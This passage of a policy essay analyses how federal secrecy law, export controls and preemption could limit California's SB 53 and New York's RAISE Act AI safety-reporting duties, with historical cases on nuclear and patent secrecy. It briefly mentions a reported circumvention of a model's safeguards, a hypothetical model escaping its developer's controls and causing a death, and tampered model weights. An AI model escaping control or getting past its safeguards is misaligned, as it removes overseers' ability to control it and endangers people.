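None of these federal measures suspended SB 53, and developers still had to publish safety plans and transparency reports. But the unpublished framework could affect these state duties in ways that outsiders can't see. California may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, but it can hardly judge whether the framework is strict enough without having read it.

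The June order also calls for confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements when the government gets early access to a model. A developer's contract with such terms could trigger SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts. An engineer at the company who noticed a missing report would have no public document to check before deciding whether her employer had broken the law.

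## Whether federal secrecy law can override the state duties

Congress has never passed a secrecy law for AI research. An administration that wanted to keep a developer's safety findings from California or New York would have to use powers created for other purposes, such as those over weapon designs, patents and exports. Several of these powers cover information that a company produced with its own money. But in most cases they would only limit the details in a state filing, and the developer would still have to file.

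| Federal power | What it covers | Does it reach a company's self-funded work? | Effect on a state filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Information the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned | Only if the government gains ownership or control | Removes classified passages |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Yes, once the company applies for a patent | Removes details of the invention |
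| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons and nuclear material | Yes, from the moment the data exists | Removes nuclear data |
| Export controls | Sending or releasing controlled technology to foreigners | Yes | Very little |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Cyber threat information that companies share | Yes, but it doesn't silence the company | Almost none |
| Federal contracts and clearances | Whatever the company or employee agreed to | Yes, if the terms say so | A contract can suspend a duty in California, but not in New York |

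### Classification needs a government claim on the information

Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), covers only information that the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned. The order does not define "control". Officials could fairly argue that they controlled a company's discovery if the company had accepted secrecy terms in return for government testing, but not if they had merely heard about it.

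A federal contractor that creates information it believes should be classified must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A developer with a Pentagon contract would have this duty for results from that project, but the contract would not give the government control of the company's other research.

The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and damaging. This partly answers the worry that a Chinese analyst could learn a lot by comparing every developer's safety reports. A federal office that made the same comparison could classify its own analysis, but it could not use that power to classify the reports, which would still be on the companies' websites.

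The order bans using classification to conceal violations of law, which plainly rules out classifying a test result to hide the fact that a developer broke SB 53. An official who knowingly or negligently violates the ban can lose their job. But the ban is much less useful when a result is both embarrassing and dangerous, because an official can truthfully cite the danger as the reason for classifying it.

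The executive branch itself also enforces the ban. People with authorized access can challenge a classification, and the White House order promises them an impartial review without retribution. They can then appeal to a panel of officials from six agencies and offices, but the president can change the panel's decisions. An employee without a clearance has no right to use this process.

State officials could still receive some classified information. A 2010 executive order created a program for giving them clearances, so federal agencies could clear a few people in California's Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general's office. An agency head can also authorize disclosure to people without clearances when it is needed to respond to an imminent threat to life. But both routes depend on federal officials being willing to inform the state.

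### Patent secrecy and nuclear data

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies more directly to private work. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Someone who willfully violates an order can lose the patent claim and go to prison for up to two years. An owner who obeys can seek compensation.

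The government can impose a secrecy order on an invention even if it paid for none of the research, but only after the company applies for a patent. AI developers can avoid an order by keeping a training method as a trade secret. Even a developer under a secrecy order could tell California that its model had crossed a danger threshold, as long as it didn't disclose how the invention worked.

The Atomic Energy Act can restrict information even if no one has filed an application. Its "restricted data" category covers data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The catastrophic risks in SB 53 include expert-level help with a nuclear weapon. If a developer tests for that risk and the model produces a workable design, the transcript may be restricted data before any official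 has seen it. Courts have not decided how the rule applies to machine-written text.

The government can ask a court to stop publication of restricted data. In 1979 it obtained a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine whose writer had worked out, without access to classified documents, how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. A state transparency report would rarely cause such a dispute, since the developer only has to summarize its assessment and can keep the transcript private.

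The act does not cover biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, which make up most of what frontier developers test for. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI findings on those subjects secret from the moment they are produced.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Export controls can act fastest. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

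Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such a letter binds the company immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation normally requires (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

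The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had seen only a narrow trick that revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

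In a second letter on June 26, the Commerce Department let chosen partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 but left the restriction on Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). It also recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but did not elaborate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic announced on June 30 that the department had relaxed the controls, and Fable was back worldwide by the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

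The order stopped people from using two Anthropic products, but it did not affect the company's other models or prevent the company from speaking publicly. Anthropic announced the order the same day and described the alleged weakness. Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons at that time. Bloomberg printed the letter four days later. A license requirement for access to a model also does not excuse its developer from publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident to California.

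Even the control on access had a doubtful legal basis. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet restricted access for every foreigner. It also treated a conversation with a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the regulations, because the user receives an answer, not the weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

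The government's best reply is that a rival can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to the way a determined engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country still does not cover that version. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, a week before the government relaxed the controls.

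Rozenshtein thinks export controls fit model weights best, and the state laws never require a developer to hand over weights. The export regulations generally exempt information that a company publishes publicly, so they would generally not cover a safety plan on a public website. A confidential report sent from San Francisco to Sacramento does not leave the country, so it could count as an export only if it contained controlled technology and a foreign citizen without permanent residence read it.

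The threat of another letter may affect state disclosure more than the first letter's legal reach does. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the White House's voluntary process. A developer that could suddenly lose its main product has a strong reason to agree when an official informally asks it to redact more. No court would review that request, and the public might never hear of it.

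### Sharing agreements, contracts and clearances

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share signs of hacking and ways to defend against it. Once they give such information to a federal agency, public records laws, including state ones, cannot force its release. Officials cited the act in October when they refused to release the framework for testing AI models. But the act protects only what companies share under it, and does not prohibit a developer from publishing the same facts or reporting them to California.

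Congress let the act lapse on October 1, 2025, revived it that November and later extended it to September 30, 2026. The October refusal does not prove that Congress has renewed it since, because the act still protects information that companies shared before it expired. Officials could therefore rely on it for older records even without a renewal.

Contracts are more powerful because a company can agree not to speak about its own work. A standard clause in many defense contracts bars the contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the project without an official's approval. If a model failed during such a project and the official refused approval, the developer could plausibly invoke SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts. The developer would have to ask first, because the contract does not strictly conflict with SB 53 if the official would have approved the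 release.

The Pentagon also has considerable leverage over what companies sign. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A presidential memorandum of June 6 then authorized the government to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy. Neither step concerned state safety reports, but a company that wants federal work may be less willing to insist on its own terms after seeing how the government treated Anthropic.

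A security clearance binds the individual who receives it, through a signed, lifelong promise not to disclose classified information to unauthorized people. An engineer who signs could still discuss unclassified work from before she had a clearance. More AI staff may soon need clearances. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise developers to consider obtaining them to prepare for the government's classified tests.

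### Three ways federal law can displace state law

Preemption rests on the Constitution, which makes valid federal law supreme. Courts recognize three kinds.

**Express preemption** happens when Congress says in a statute that it is displacing state law. LawAI's example is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services".

Congress has also used express preemption to protect a secret program from state disclosure demands. After newspapers revealed that phone companies had helped the National Security Agency collect Americans' communications, officials in several states began investigating the companies. The Bush administration sued to stop them, citing national security. In 2007 a federal judge in California refused to block the inquiries. In 2008 Congress barred states from investigating such help or requiring companies to disclose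 it, and the judge then ruled for the government. One trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, but the case suggests that an administration may need Congress to pass a law blocking state inquiries, even when the secrets are real.

Under **conflict preemption**, federal law can override a state law even if Congress hasn't explicitly said so. This happens when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal law. A developer will seldom be unable to obey both laws when it publishes a document, because the California Legislature lets it redact whatever it must "to comply with any federal or state law".

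The administration could make a better argument that state disclosures obstruct national policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The majority held that the law interfered with agreements in which the president had chosen a voluntary approach to claims on those policies. A lawyer could argue that SB 53 interferes with national policy in the same way, since the White House has also chosen a voluntary framework for AI, partly because of competition with China.

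But in *Garamendi* the president had signed agreements with foreign governments. For AI there is only an executive order on a domestic program, and the administration has proposed exchanging incident warnings with China. The Supreme Court also held in 2008 that a president could not turn a treaty into binding domestic law without Congress, which makes it harder to argue that a policy preference alone can displace a state statute.

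**Field preemption** applies when federal regulation is so complete that it leaves no room for the states. Nuclear safety is the standard example. Federal regulation of frontier AI is far from that complete, because participation in the main federal review is voluntary and the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. Except where nuclear data is involved, field preemption is the weakest of the three arguments against SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

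### The campaign against state AI laws

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 told agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order did not repeal any state law. The firm expects the government to argue that requiring a safety plan compels speech, or that differing state rules burden national commerce. The firm also describes a review of whether state bias rules force models to give false answers.

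Those arguments have little to do with secrecy. A company that wins a compelled-speech case gains the right to stay silent, but it could still publish everything. Someone who fears that safety reports help China would want to forbid publication, and the First Amendment would then be an obstacle for the government.

The president's order set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, but had not done so when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) appeared that spring. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that Colorado's was the only state law the order named.

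In April the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. This was apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups and between the sexes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such rule, so a victory in Colorado would do little to threaten them.

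No reported lawsuit appears to challenge either SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The closest case concerns a separate California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused xAI's request to block the law, and the company appealed. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, California told the appeals court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency. A ruling against California could help companies challenge SB 53's requirements to publish documents, but probably not its requirements for confidential incident reports, which have a different purpose and audience.

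Despite federal pressure, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the December order, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that New York's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on November 17 and that a state office had opened registration for large developers.

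Congress could settle the question by expressly overriding the state duties, but it has so far declined to do so. In July 2025, after weeks of intense debate (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. LawAI notes that the moratorium, as worded, covered almost any state law regulating AI models or systems, except general laws and a few others.

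A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 is narrower. For three years, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. The three main proposals before Congress in early December would leave stronger state laws in force. Anthropic's leaked draft would override some, but it too was a plan for overseeing AI, not for keeping safety reports secret.

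### An employee whose report later becomes classified

Suppose an engineer runs the hacking tests at the company whose model can break into an operating system used by hospitals. She thinks her managers are ignoring a risk to hundreds of patients. In March she sends the test results to California's attorney general, one of the recipients to whom SB 53 protects disclosures. In May the National Security Agency runs its classified tests on the same model and finds the same flaws, and an official marks the result Secret.

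The government can't make her March report criminal by classifying the results in May. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to willfully give national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it. The main provision does not require the information to be formally classified, so a prosecutor could in theory argue that it already covered her results in March. That case would be weak, because courts have generally required proof that the government itself was guarding the information, and in March the results belonged to a private company. A separate provision on codes and communications intelligence applies only to information that was classified at the time of the disclosure.

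In June an investigator calls the engineer with questions. If she knows that the government has classified the flaws, describing them again could be a crime, even though the investigator has had her report for three months. Under the White House order, disclosing information does not automatically declassify it. Keeping copies on her laptop is also risky, because the Espionage Act punishes people who keep defense information without authorization. The Act has no exception for someone who acted to protect the public.

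She could argue that the agency classified only its own test and that her results still belong to the company. This argument is strong if the company never gave the government control of its work, but it would be frightening to test as a defendant in a criminal trial.

She can still tell the investigator that the company skipped an assessment it had promised in its safety plan, who made that decision, and when, provided none of this reveals the classified flaws. The attorney general could pursue a violation of SB 53 on that evidence alone.

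The classification order provides sanctions for federal staff and contractors, not for lawyers in the California attorney general's office, but the Espionage Act applies to everyone. Federal officials would probably ask California to return the attorney general's copy of the report or lock it away. A cooperative administration could give security clearances to two or three state investigators so they could keep working on it, but a hostile one could refuse. SB 53 exempts the report from public records requests and requires the attorney general to weigh national security before sharing it.

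**Whom she can tell about the secret details.** After May, a safe recipient needs a clearance, a need to know and authority to hear the complaint. Depending on her job, that could include:

- the inspector general of the agency that classified the result;
- the intelligence committees of Congress, through their procedures for secret complaints;
- federal officials who oversee the testing;
- cleared managers at her own company who work on the problem.

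Federal whistleblower law gives her little protection in these conversations. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees, and a separate set of laws covers people who work for intelligence agencies, including contractors. Another law protects employees of ordinary federal contractors when they report dangers, but gives them no new right to disclose classified information. If her work had nothing to do with a federal contract, she might not have protection under any of these laws.

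SB 53 fills some of this gap by barring her employer from punishing her for reporting to a "federal authority", which should include a cleared inspector general. This state law may therefore be her best protection against dismissal, but it cannot authorize her to disclose anything that federal law forbids.

By summer, the company has moved the hacking tests into a classified project, and the employee needs a clearance to keep her job. If the government revokes or refuses it, the company can say that it dismissed her because she could no longer do the work. That explanation might meet even SB 53's demanding standard of proof. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employment board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance, and courts have since been reluctant to review such decisions.

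Federal law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance to punish certain lawful reports. But it protects reports to federal recipients such as inspectors general, and an employee who suffers retaliation mostly has to appeal within the executive branch. Because her March report went to a state, her clearance may not be protected, even though the report was legal and California law protected her from retaliation by her employer.

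If a whistleblower sues her company for retaliation, the federal government can intervene and claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. She might need secret test results to prove that she had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe, and the company might need them to show that she was careless. Some courts dismiss the whole case when a defendant cannot present a valid defense without the secret evidence.

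SB 53's rule on the burden of proof would then not help her. She would have a stronger case if the evidence of retaliation were unrelated to the flaws, such as an email from an executive ordering her dismissal for talking to the state. A judge could hear that case without learning how the flaws could be used to break into a hospital.

### Which conflicts redaction cannot settle

Redaction resolves almost every conflict over the published safety plans and transparency reports, because a developer can remove a secret without asking permission. The redaction clause does not cover incident reports, but a developer can often leave secrets out of those too, because California requires only a short, plain statement. For example, a developer could write "A model escaped our controls and a person died" without disclosing a classified flaw.

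State reporting fails when the event itself is secret. For example, a foreign spy service might alter a model's weights and cause a death, and American intelligence might learn of it from an agent inside that service. Any report might expose the agent. The developer would have to obey federal secrecy law, and SB 53 already yields to valid federal law in such a case, so California's officials might never know that a report was missing.

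A developer that builds a model only for an intelligence agency would normally still have to publish a transparency report, because the California and New York laws both count giving a model to a third party for use as deployment, and neither definition excludes a federal agency. The report would reveal that the model exists, however much the developer redacted. In California, a contract that kept the model secret could remove the duty. New York has no such exception, so the developer would need either a court ruling that federal law preempts the state duty or a new federal law.

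Redaction also lets a company leave out a fact but not lie about it. If officials asked a developer to blame a delayed release on a chip shortage when the real reason was a dangerous new capability, the statement could violate SB 53's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The developer could usually keep the secret just as well by declining to comment.

The engineer's case is harder to fix because redaction is available to companies, and an employee who reports her employer cannot ask its lawyers what to remove. Congress could let a cleared official quickly review such a report and pass an unclassified version to the state. It could also forbid agencies from revoking a clearance over a report that was lawful when the employee made it. Neither change would require overriding SB 53.

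The federal government would have to override the state duties if it wanted to stop the reports altogether, on the theory that unclassified safety information helps China when analysts put it together. No existing secrecy power covers private companies' ordinary safety documents as a class. Only Congress could clearly create such a power, and the First Amendment would limit how far it could go in forbidding companies to publish their own unclassified findings.

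## What secrecy has cost in safety, accountability and innovation

Before passing a law to stop the state safety reports, Congress would need some idea of the harm the secrecy would do. Nobody can measure that for AI yet, because the federal secrecy of 2026 is only months old and outsiders cannot see most of what it covers. But nuclear regulators, intelligence agencies and the patent office have kept important information secret for years, and auditors and scholars have studied some of the results.

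### The uranium spill in Erwin, Tennessee

Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company in the small town of Erwin, makes uranium fuel for the US Navy. It also dilutes weapons-grade uranium for commercial power plants, and that operation had a serious accident on March 6, 2006.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006; Dissemination of Information* (2007), workers preparing to move an unused glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material, opened and drained its filters but did not reseal the system tightly. During the next transfer of highly enriched uranium solution, about 35 liters leaked into the glovebox and then onto the floor. Workers had reported a yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before, but supervisors never fully investigated because they assumed it was harmless natural uranium left over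 from a test.

If enough of the solution had collected in the glovebox or in an elevator pit in the floor, it could have started an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction. The whole transfer contained more than enough solution for this. The commission thought a chain reaction would probably have given at least one worker a dose high enough to cause acute illness or death.

The public did not hear about the spill for 13 months. In May 2004 the office that runs the Navy's reactor program had complained in a classified letter that the commission was publishing too much about the Erwin plant and a similar one in Lynchburg, Virginia. That August the commission's staff adopted a rule that marked nearly all documents about the two plants "Official Use Only". The label is for unclassified information, so nobody had to show that each document qualified for classification. The staff put the same label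 on the rule itself. The commission's chairman, Dale Klein (2007), explained in a letter to Congress that the rule mentioned the classified complaint and that it described which public files the commission would remove.

Some people did know about the spill. Klein wrote that the commission gave Tennessee's radiation officials its inspection report in June 2006 and that its inspector at the plant talked to the mayor of Erwin in the weeks after the spill. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2006), a public notice from that May, disclosed that the processing line was in "safe-shutdown mode". But the spill became public only through the annual report on serious incidents that Congress requires from the commission. The commissioners took a special vote to get around their own rule and name the plant in that report, according to CBS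 News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, an Associated Press story. A legal duty to disclose therefore ended the silence, and SB 53's duties could similarly limit an agency's informal secrecy about AI.

Confidential oversight worked in this case, because officials who knew the details acted on them while the public knew nothing. The company halted work with highly enriched uranium in the area, removed the glovebox and its pipes, and filled the elevator pit with concrete. The commission sent an inspection team, carried out three reviews before letting the line restart, and in February 2007 ordered the company to improve its safety culture.

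There is also no evidence that secrecy caused the spill. The Associated Press counted nine violations or test failures at the plant since 2005, none of which the public heard about at the time. Nobody can show that public attention to the earlier ones would have made supervisors more careful about the yellow liquid, though one could argue that it would have.

The loss of accountability is much better documented. The secrecy rule covered 45 license amendments and about 1,900 documents, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007). People have a legal right to request a hearing on such amendments, but they can't use it if they don't know an amendment exists. Klein admitted that the commission had not explicitly considered this right when it adopted the rule, although it did keep publishing notices of significant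 licensing actions. After the commission published the safety order in July 2007, it received six hearing requests within weeks. Members of Congress also began asking why the company had not paid a fine.

On August 31, 2007, the commissioners overturned the rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC to Release Documents Regarding Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies* (2007) announced that staff would redact sensitive passages and publish the rest, which they expected to finish by the following May. According to the Commission's *NRC Releases Event Reports for Nuclear Fuel Services and BWXT Facilities* (2008), staff released 58 incident reports, and most of what they removed was information identifying buildings, which suggests that the reports had needed little secrecy.

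The Navy had reason to be concerned, since both plants hold uranium that a thief would want and the Navy's reactor office had given specific examples of risky disclosures. But the commission withheld nearly all the documents when only some posed a problem. The federal government's secrecy about AI spread similarly in 2026, from a classified benchmark to an unclassified set of rules. Like Nuclear Fuel Services, some AI developers serve both the military and the public, which makes it tempting to treat all their work as a military secret.

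Closed oversight would probably work less well for AI than it did in Erwin. The nuclear commission had an inspector at the plant and could keep the line shut until it was satisfied. California's Office of Emergency Services has no inspectors inside AI companies, and SB 53 does not let it switch off a model. Physicists also know how much uranium, in what shape of container, can start a chain reaction. Nobody has an equally well-established way to measure whether a model might escape human control, so a small group of officials is more likely to misjudge the danger.

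### What happened to workers who complained of reprisals

People who put secrecy first say that a worried employee can tell officials with clearances instead of the public. Intelligence officers and nuclear weapons workers already have this arrangement, and their experience gives some idea of how well it would protect an engineer at an AI company.

The best figures come from the FBI, which is part of the intelligence community. An FBI employee who suffers a reprisal can complain to Justice Department investigators, then take the case to a separate office for a decision, and then appeal to the deputy attorney general's office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Whistleblower Protection* (2024) that the investigators closed 272 complaints from 2018 through 2022, and that the offices that decide cases and hear appeals closed 50.

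| FBI reprisal complaints | 2009–2013 | 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by the deciding and appeals offices | 16 | 50 |
| Did not meet the basic legal requirements | 9 | 24 |
| Ended in an order to correct the reprisal | 3 | 4 |
| Settled | 0 | 8 |
| Closed within a year | 7 | 21 |
| Investigators' closures partly because the employee had told the wrong person | 50% | About 4% |

A case can count as both corrected and settled, so at most 12 of the 50 later complaints ended with an order or a settlement. That doesn't prove the system was unfair, because some complaints lack merit and GAO did not re-decide the cases. The figures also cover only what happened to the employees, and an agent can receive back pay even if nobody fixes the problem she reported.

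Delay is a clearer failing. The longest case took about six and a half years and ended in mediation. ChatGPT did not exist six and a half years ago. An AI researcher who waited that long for a favorable ruling would get it after the model at issue had gone out of use.

The bottom row of the table is the most directly relevant to AI whistleblower laws. In the earlier period, half of the complaints GAO examined on this point failed partly because the employee had told someone the rules did not name. In at least 14 of those 19 cases, that person was a supervisor or another manager. Congress changed the law in 2016 to protect reports to direct supervisors, and the share fell to about 4 percent. An honest employee can therefore go unprotected because they reported to someone who is not on the approved list, which is a good reason to worry that SB 53's list leaves out private evaluators such as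 METR. The 2016 change also shows that lawmakers can fix a confidential reporting channel without protecting disclosures to the press.

The legal fix was slow to reach employees. The Justice Department took seven years to update its regulations to match the new law, although its staff followed the law in the meantime. GAO found that one employee had reported to the wrong office and attached the outdated rules to the complaint.

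The Pentagon's inspector general, who handles complaints from civilian staff and contractors, including some in intelligence, has also been slow to complete investigations. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2017) found that over 83 percent of the reprisal investigations the office closed in fiscal years 2013 through 2015 missed their deadlines. Investigations for contractors averaged 285 days in 2015, against a legal target of 180. Those for one large group of civilian employees averaged 608 days, against a target of 240. These averages had been improving, but GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019) found that about 85 percent of the office's investigations into reprisals and misconduct by senior officials were still running late in fiscal 2018.

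Nuclear weapons contractors are a closer match for AI companies, because they are private employers doing dangerous work for the government. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016) reviewed 87 whistleblower case files and found that the department had issued only two violation notices for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. The department also let contractors assess for themselves whether their staff felt free to speak up. Only about 5 percent of workers responded to some of the contractors' surveys, and contractor officials said that some workers doubted the surveys were anonymous. Independent reviewers found problems, while many of the contractors' own assessments overstated how open the contractors were.

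When workers took concerns directly to the Energy Department, partly because they feared their bosses, the department often sent the complaints back to the contractor, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*. One contractor employee lost her job, allegedly because she had cooperated with GAO.

The department has since made several improvements. From January 2017 it could fine contractors for retaliating against workers who reported nuclear safety concerns, and a 2019 order set out when it may pass a complaint back. Its own assessors have begun checking the surveys. SB 53 similarly requires AI developers to run their own anonymous channels, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check whether employees trust those channels.

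*U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*, a press account, describes an unpublished review of 190 alleged reprisals at six agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. The agencies had sided with the whistleblower in only one case, after 742 days. The review ended before it was finished, so the figure is not official, and outsiders cannot judge how many of the other 189 people had a good case or whether the secret channels for whistleblowers worked.

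### Secret patents in the Second World War

Secrecy can also slow the research it is supposed to protect. Gross (2022) measured this in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, using the wartime orders that stopped American inventors from disclosing the contents of their patent applications.

Congress authorized patent secrecy orders in July 1940, and the patent office issued more than 11,000. They covered about one in 25 patent applications filed during the war, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. In radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and a few other fields, more than half of applications became secret at the height of the war. Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives and traced 6,353 that had become patents by 1979. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project because the government kept those secret after the war.

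He could not simply compare secret inventions with open ones, because officials had chosen the important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as typical patents from the same field and year, so a naive comparison would suggest that secrecy made inventions more influential.

Gross used the end of the war to get around this problem. The government lifted almost all remaining secrecy orders on November 30, 1945, so a patent application from 1940 could have been secret for years, but one from 1945 only for months. For each filing year, Gross compared later citations of secret patents with those of open patents in the same field. If long secrecy did harm, secret patents from 1940 should have fewer citations relative to open ones than secret patents from 1945 do.

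Among secret patents from inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive any later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from inventions three to four years after the original and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy caused a "missing generation" of follow-up inventions but did not suppress the ideas permanently. He found no detectable effect for the research office's contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with reliable partners.

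The larger the share of a company's wartime patent applications that became secret, the less likely it was to patent in the same field afterward. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was concentrated among small companies and those without government research contracts. Gross can't be sure whether these companies stopped inventing in that field or only stopped applying for patents. He thinks it's more likely that they stopped inventing, because large companies would have found it easier to switch from patents to trade secrets, and they changed less.

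A case study of the chemical company Du Pont suggests that secrecy delayed products too. Gross searched five of the company's catalogs for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The secrecy orders seem to have kept sensitive inventions out of print. Gross followed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Stems from secret patents were no more common than the others in published patents and books until 1945, when their use jumped. This is good evidence, but it cannot show whether foreign spies obtained the inventions anyway.

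The orders were also much easier to impose than to lift. Officials from four agencies reviewed the applications, and any one agency's recommendation was enough for an order. Lifting it early required the other three to agree, which took two to six months. One official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to play it safe and leave an order in place. An agency that decides whether to publish an AI test result has the same incentive, because people will blame it for publishing a result that causes harm but rarely for withholding a useful one.

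Gross's results apply more to keeping AI research methods secret than to keeping safety reports secret, so they bear mainly on the national lockdown that Leopold Aschenbrenner wants. Even that lockdown might do less harm than the wartime orders did, because the leading AI companies already publish few of their important methods. But the orders added a delay of roughly two and a half years for early applications, which would be a very long time in AI.

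The results for contractors suggest that secrecy could do less harm if companies with access to secret work could share it with one another. But that would leave small developers in the position of the small firms in Gross's study. Research on monitoring and controlling models could also suffer if companies could no longer read about each other's failures, although nobody has measured that effect.

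### How secrecy helps risky projects start

There is also a serious argument that secrecy can produce inventions that openness would prevent. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) ask why secretive agencies such as the CIA have helped create some radical technologies, including the reconnaissance satellite, even though studies of organizations generally find that people invent more when they share ideas freely with colleagues.

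They explain this with a mathematical model of a researcher who has a risky idea and a manager who must approve it. The idea goes through three steps:

1. In an open agency, the manager would know about even a small trial and take the blame if it went wrong. The manager therefore refuses, although the idea might be very valuable.
2. In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the trial without telling the manager. This costs the researcher more, because less of the blame for a failure falls on anyone else.
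3. If the trial goes well, the researcher shows the manager the results, and the manager can approve the project with much less risk.

In this model, the manager chooses not to watch the researcher, even if watching is free and would reveal everything, because a manager who looked would have to stop the trial and would lose the chance of a breakthrough. This can happen even when the manager and the researcher want exactly the same thing.

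Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with two CIA projects from the early Cold War. CORONA produced the reconnaissance satellite. MKULTRA was an attempt to master mind control, and its exposure in the 1970s influenced intelligence reforms for decades. The model predicts that secretive agencies will try more extreme ideas, some of them terrible, but not that their projects will be better on average. Joseph and Poznansky offer a theory with historical illustrations, whereas Gross measured an effect across thousands of patents.

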